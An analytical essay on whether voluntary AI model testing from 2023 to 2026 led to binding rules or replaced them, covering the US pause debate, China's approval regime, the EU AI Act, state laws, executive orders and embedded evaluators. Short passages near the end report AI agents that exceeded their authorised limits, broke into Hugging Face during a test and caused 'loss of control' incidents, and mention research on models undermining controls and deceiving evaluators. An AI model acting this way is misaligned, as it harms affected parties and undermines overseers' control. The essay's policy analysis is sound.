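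Altman opposed the pause and proposed testing instead. He said the important things were audits, red teaming and safety standards that a model must pass before training, "not a calendar clock pause". He asked whether everyone would pause for another six months when the first six ran out. He expected that developers would sometimes find something they didn't understand and need to stop, but he hadn't yet seen a reason to. This amounted to a conditional commitment, and it is some of the clearest evidence from 2023 of a company presenting tests as the alternative to a stricter policy.

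Altman also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. If that was accurate, a pause that year would have set OpenAI back less than its competitors. The company opposed it anyway, perhaps because a first pause would have made a second one easier to demand.

Politicians objected to a pause on different grounds. Blumenthal said that "the world won't wait" and that America's adversaries were moving ahead. Cory Booker said that nobody had the power to enforce a pause, and added, "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race."

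Booker was right that no enforcement body existed, but none existed for licensing either, and he wanted Congress to create that one. A short pause within the United States might have been easier to enforce than licensing, because officials would only have had to check whether a handful of companies were running very large training jobs, not judge whether a model was safe. Altman had told the same hearing that the chip supply chain and the small number of competitive chips gave the United States a way to set standards that other countries would follow. If that leverage could support global licensing, it could have supported a pause too.

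A worldwide pause would have been much harder. Governments had no agreed way to inspect one another's data centres, and a country that cheated might gain a military advantage. The argument about China is weaker against a six-month halt by American companies, because it depends on how close Chinese developers were, which Blumenthal did not say. The argument also counted against licensing. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency, Altman's first answer was that it might slow American companies and let China or someone else get ahead.

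No government adopted the pause. The White House collected promises from AI companies to test their models, and Britain invited the companies to a summit, while training continued. The evidence that politicians and companies didn't want a pause is strong, because they said so in public and gave their reasons. A short domestic pause was probably workable, though no country tried one. An indefinite worldwide pause, which Yudkowsky wanted, probably wasn't workable in 2023. Even if politicians had been more willing, they would have needed years to build a way to verify compliance.

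### What China required in August 2023

While American senators worried about losing a race with China, the Chinese government was making companies there wait for approval. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Providers of public services that could influence public opinion had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The filing requirement was formally only registration, but Guha and colleagues note that many registration schemes also require official approval, which turns the registrar into a licensing agency. China's scheme worked much like that. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March and opened it to the general public on 31 August, after the government had cleared it.

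This was a deployment licence, in Anderljung and colleagues' terms. It did not cover research or systems that a company kept from the public, so Chinese developers could train whatever they liked. It came quickly because the government was adding to powers it already had, and no legislature had to spend years debating whether to create an agency. The Cyberspace Administration of China already supervised online content, and Chinese internet companies had been filing their recommendation algorithms since 2022.

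China also didn't wait for the science of evaluation to mature. A technical standard issued in February 2024 required providers to test a sample of their models' answers against a pass mark of 90%. The test is crude, but it has a pass mark, which Britain's institute refused to set.

The Chinese tests were largely about politics, which limits the comparison. Senator Chris Coons complained in May that China insisted its AI reinforce the core values of the Communist Party. An official can read an answer about Tiananmen Square and decide whether the party would object, which is far easier than working out whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The American constitution would also forbid a government agency from blocking a chatbot because of its political opinions. China's experience therefore doesn't show that the United States could have run a good licensing scheme for dangerous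 capabilities in 2023.

China's example shows that a government can require approval before the tests are good, if it already has the legal power and cares enough about the harm. This counts against the strongest form of the measurement explanation, that rules had to wait for better tests. The explanation that governments lacked capacity holds up better, although China's main advantage seems to have been its legal powers, which Britain and the United States could not have gained by hiring more AI researchers.

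## Did testing lead to binding rules or take their place?

People who backed testing in 2023 and people who distrusted it made opposite predictions about whether it would lead to binding rules. Supporters thought voluntary tests would produce the methods, trained staff and organisations that a law would eventually need. To regulate, a legislature would then only have to make the existing tests compulsory.

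Critics thought the tests would take up the effort that could have won such a law. Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to ControlAI, makes this argument most directly. He thinks a test is of little use unless a law stops developers from releasing models that do badly, and in early 2026 he saw no such law. Yet evaluations had become the usual choice for people who feared extinction and wanted to work between research and policy. On his account, people who might have campaigned for a law were building tests instead.

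A commenter on his essay suggested another way tests could delay regulation. If an evaluator truthfully tells an official that today's model can't cause a catastrophe, the official may worry less about next year's model.

Both mechanisms are plausible, but Alfour doesn't name a bill that failed because its natural supporters were writing tests, and people who are good at measuring a model's hacking skills might not have been good lobbyists. A commenter on the other side said that evaluators had often helped to get laws passed and listed several, but didn't explain what evaluators had done for any of them. The laws that legislators passed, and what they removed from them beforehand, are more useful evidence.

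### What the laws require

| Measure | What it requires on testing | Does a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it | Not automatically, but regulators can demand changes or take the model off the market |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Testing before release and annual outside audits | Yes, if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
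| California, SB 53 | The developer must publish its testing plan, follow it and summarise the results | Only if the developer's own plan says so |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Only if the developer's own plan says so |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits | An audit finding alone doesn't |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Nothing compulsory, though developers may let the government test models early | No |
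| White House accord (2026) | A voluntary promise of internal checks and an outside evaluator | No, though companies promise to fix any issues |

The EU went furthest in making testing a legal requirement. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and to reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. The European rule would therefore cover a model trained with as much computation as GPT-4, which Biden's order would not have covered.

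A developer doesn't need permission to release a model in the EU, but a bad test result could lead the EU's AI Office to ask for more information, demand safety measures, remove the model from the market or, in extreme cases, impose a fine (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, 2024). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The office also has a legal right to test a model itself or have independent experts do it, whereas Britain's institute has to request access.

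The duties took effect in August 2025 and the enforcement powers a year later, so regulators have had little time to use these powers. They may also be hard to use. Paskov and colleagues warned that nobody had set standards for the quality of the tests, and cited research in which rewording the questions substantially changed a model's score. A company facing a $600 million fine would likely raise this in its defense. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closer to a rule against release, because companies that sign it promise to proceed only if a model's systemic risks are acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

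Supporters of testing can fairly claim Article 55 of the EU's AI Act as a success, since it made evaluation and red teaming legal duties. Voluntary testing is harder to credit for the Act as a whole. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and the EU had no institute for testing frontier models when negotiators agreed on the Article 55 duties in December 2023. Britain had such an institute but still has no AI-specific law for frontier developers. If testing institutions led to legislation, one would expect the opposite, but two cases prove little, and the EU tends to regulate technology more readily than Britain anyway.

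### What California and New York took out

California is a better comparison, because the same governor considered two bills a year apart. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of very large models to test them, pay for annual outside audits and be able to shut the models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic won some amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

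Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. His objection to the selection criteria was reasonable, but his call for evidence was odd because the bill would have made developers collect some of it.

Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders for a report on what California should do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended an approach called "trust but verify". Developers would publish more about their safety practices and pre-release testing, and the law would protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators. The report took no position on any particular bill. It acknowledged that AI evaluation lacked a rigorous science but did not treat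 this as a reason to wait, and it recommended policies that would generate evidence.

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. Its main requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they test for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as a single incident that does more than $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not specify which tests developers must run or what results their models must achieve.

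SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. This makes a conditional commitment enforceable in court. If a developer promises in its framework to hold back any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, releasing such a model breaks the law. But the developer can change the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The risk of penalties also gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible.

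New York's bill lost the same provision. As passed by the legislature in June 2025, the RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

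Illinois' SB 315 includes annual independent audits, which SB 53 does not. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it described, which the developer's own summary can't prove. But someone else would still need the power to act on the auditor's findings.

Anthropic backed the measures in all three states. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such transparency laws were no longer enough. He wanted qualified third parties to run compulsory tests for cyber skills, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a government agency would be able to block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. He had asked the Senate for a very similar system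 in July 2023, but three years of voluntary testing had not led to one.

Such a power also faces serious objections that have nothing to do with crowding out. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin (2026) doubts that compulsory tests before release would be effective, because the risks are so broad, models have so many uses, and the technology changes so quickly. He also thinks domestic rules can hold American developers to account but can't constrain development abroad. Legislators who found this convincing might have refused to give an agency the power to block models even if nobody had run a voluntary test.

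California and New York both kept duties to describe and report tests but dropped the rule that would have kept a dangerous model off the market, which shows that the testing duties were easier to pass. A critic can say that testing gave the governors a respectable alternative to a ban, and a supporter can answer that there would otherwise have been no law at all. The supporter's reading seems more likely to me in California, where Newsom had already vetoed the stronger bill.

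### What the White House asked for in 2026

The federal government was less keen on binding rules than the states were, and tried to limit the states' rules. According to Koonin, an executive order in December 2025 sought to override state AI regulation, and in March 2026 the White House urged Congress to set a single national standard.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before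 releasing them to other trusted partners. The release to partners may come before the public release.

The order says that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use the order as their authority to create such a requirement, however badly a model does on the classified tests. Congress could still pass a licensing law.

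Under an earlier draft, the government would have asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump delayed signing it after objections from industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the final version. So the companies again supported government testing in a form they could decline.

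Biden's order compelled developers to report the results of their own red teaming. Trump's order is stronger in that it lets government specialists test the models themselves, but weaker in that it compels no developer to take part. The specialists' methods are also largely hidden. The government kept the voluntary framework private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), and in September a group of advocates asked Trump, in a letter posted on ARI's website (ARI, 2026), to publish it. Supporters had expected voluntary testing to produce methods that legislators could adopt, which is difficult when the framework isn't public, though there are good reasons to keep a test of hacking skills secret.

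That June, OpenAI made the supporters' argument on its own behalf in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which describes the White House commitments and the companies' work with the government's testing center as existing "building blocks" for national rules. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the blueprint appeared alongside a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. A draft is much weaker evidence for the supporters' argument than an enacted law with compulsory tests would be.

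Instead, the next agreement was also voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." All of these companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments, Nvidia in a second round in September 2023.

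The accord is more detailed than the 2023 text about who should check the companies. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The companies also promise to make sure any problems found are fixed, whereas the 2023 commitments didn't specify what should follow a bad result. But the government doesn't appoint the auditor, and the accord sets no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. The people who decide whether a problem is fixed all answer to the company or work under contract to it.

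The accord could still lead to something binding in two ways. Its signatories accept that governments might one day have good reason to make the promised steps compulsory, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The law firm Arnold & Porter also thinks that voluntary commitments like these can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that didn't sign (*What's In A Name?*, 2026). A court might then treat a developer that skipped outside evaluation as careless, in which case voluntary testing would have strengthened liability without a new statute.

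On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that the companies would hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. No law requires them to meet either deadline.

### Whether bad results changed company decisions

Even without a law, testing might have worked if companies had acted on the results. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best case to examine because it was the first company policy to tie safeguards to test results. The original version, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels by their dangerous capabilities. Under the policy, if its models' capabilities outgrew its safeguards, Anthropic would pause training until the safeguards caught up.

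The policy affected at least one release. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical or biological weapon. It released the model, but with stricter security and filters that its earlier models had not needed.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies more on published risk reports and plans for future safety work.

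Participants in the May 2023 workshop had warned that a company might hesitate to pause alone, so it isn't surprising that Anthropic's promise weakened as models improved. The new pledge depends on Anthropic's models and safeguards, as the old one did, but also on how far ahead of its rivals the company is, which no test of Claude can measure.

This is strong evidence for part of the critics' case. The most prominent promise to act on test results lasted less than two and a half years, and no regulator could object when the company changed it. But this doesn't show that the promise kept a law from passing. SB 53 requires frameworks much like these company policies, so the policies may have made that law easier to write.

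Alfour went further, writing that, as far as he knew, no model had ever been "blocked, postponed or constrained before deployment". Opus 4 was already a counterexample, at least to "constrained". According to Fortune, Anthropic later restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and large technology companies, and had added another 150 organisations by June 2026.

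OpenAI provided a clearer counterexample that September, when it shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

The decision shows that a bad result can stop a release, even one that a company has scheduled and would presumably have profited from. But OpenAI ran the tests, judged the results and made the choice itself, so GPT-6.1 doesn't contradict Alfour's narrower claim that no external evaluation had ever forced a company to do anything. OpenAI also had another reason for caution, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test two months earlier.

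The result that stopped GPT-6.1 also differed in kind from those policymakers had emphasised in 2023. The model had exceeded its authority, which is an alignment problem. OpenAI could have accepted the same hacking skills in a system that stayed within its limits, so a dangerous capability evaluation alone might not have stopped the release.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This was meant to fix a longstanding weakness of voluntary testing, that outsiders see only what a company shows them.

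But in the negotiations that followed, both companies sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic became more flexible, and on 15 October it announced terms with METR. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material.

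These terms are much better than the confidentiality agreements METR used to work under. Other evaluators working with Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish.

Independence is also a problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic directly pays Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, for its work, and the two already run a joint business group. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may not be financially dependent on the company. But a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other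 significant business with the labs they assess.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a narrow task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes.
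- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and plans a separate test of the company's monitoring.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations detect behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

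Many safety researchers thought this fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

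OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and concludes that the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord but not Altman's earlier pledge. He is still glad it exists, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it.

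The embedded evaluators are some of the best evidence that voluntary testing can prepare for legislation. A legislature making evaluation compulsory would have to decide what evaluators may see, whether they may interview staff, what a company may redact and who settles disputes. Companies and evaluators are now trying out answers to all of these questions. But evaluators embedded at Anthropic or OpenAI still can't stop a release, and the companies could use their presence to argue that a stronger rule is unnecessary. According to Reuters, companies present external evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing it down.

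### What would settle the question

The crowding-out argument is hard to prove or refute because we can't observe what would have happened since 2023 without voluntary testing, but the legislative record could provide some evidence. If drafters of SB 53 or the AI Act relied on evaluators' advice and methods, that would support the claim that testing prepared the way for law. The critics would have support if legislators voted against stronger bills because companies were already testing voluntarily. It would be weaker evidence if companies only made this argument, since without voluntary testing they might have made a different one.

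Judging Alfour's claim about wasted effort requires a different kind of evidence, about what evaluators and their funders would otherwise have done. If most of them would have campaigned for regulation, testing drew significant effort away from that campaign. But if most would have taken ordinary research jobs at AI companies, closing the evaluation groups would have given campaigners very little extra help.

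The EU will provide the most direct test of whether compulsory evaluation has any force. Supporters will have a strong case if the AI Office makes a company fix or withdraw a model because of a bad result. If serious results accumulate and the office never acts, the duty to evaluate will look much more like the voluntary arrangements it was meant to improve on. In the United States, the equivalent test is whether Congress turns the accord into law and whether that law lets anyone block a release.

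A lawsuit may provide some evidence sooner. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. If a court used records from OpenAI's own tests to restrict what the company may do, voluntary testing would have helped produce a binding rule, though only after the harm. Such a ruling could also make other companies more reluctant to look for problems, as participants in the 2023 workshop had feared.
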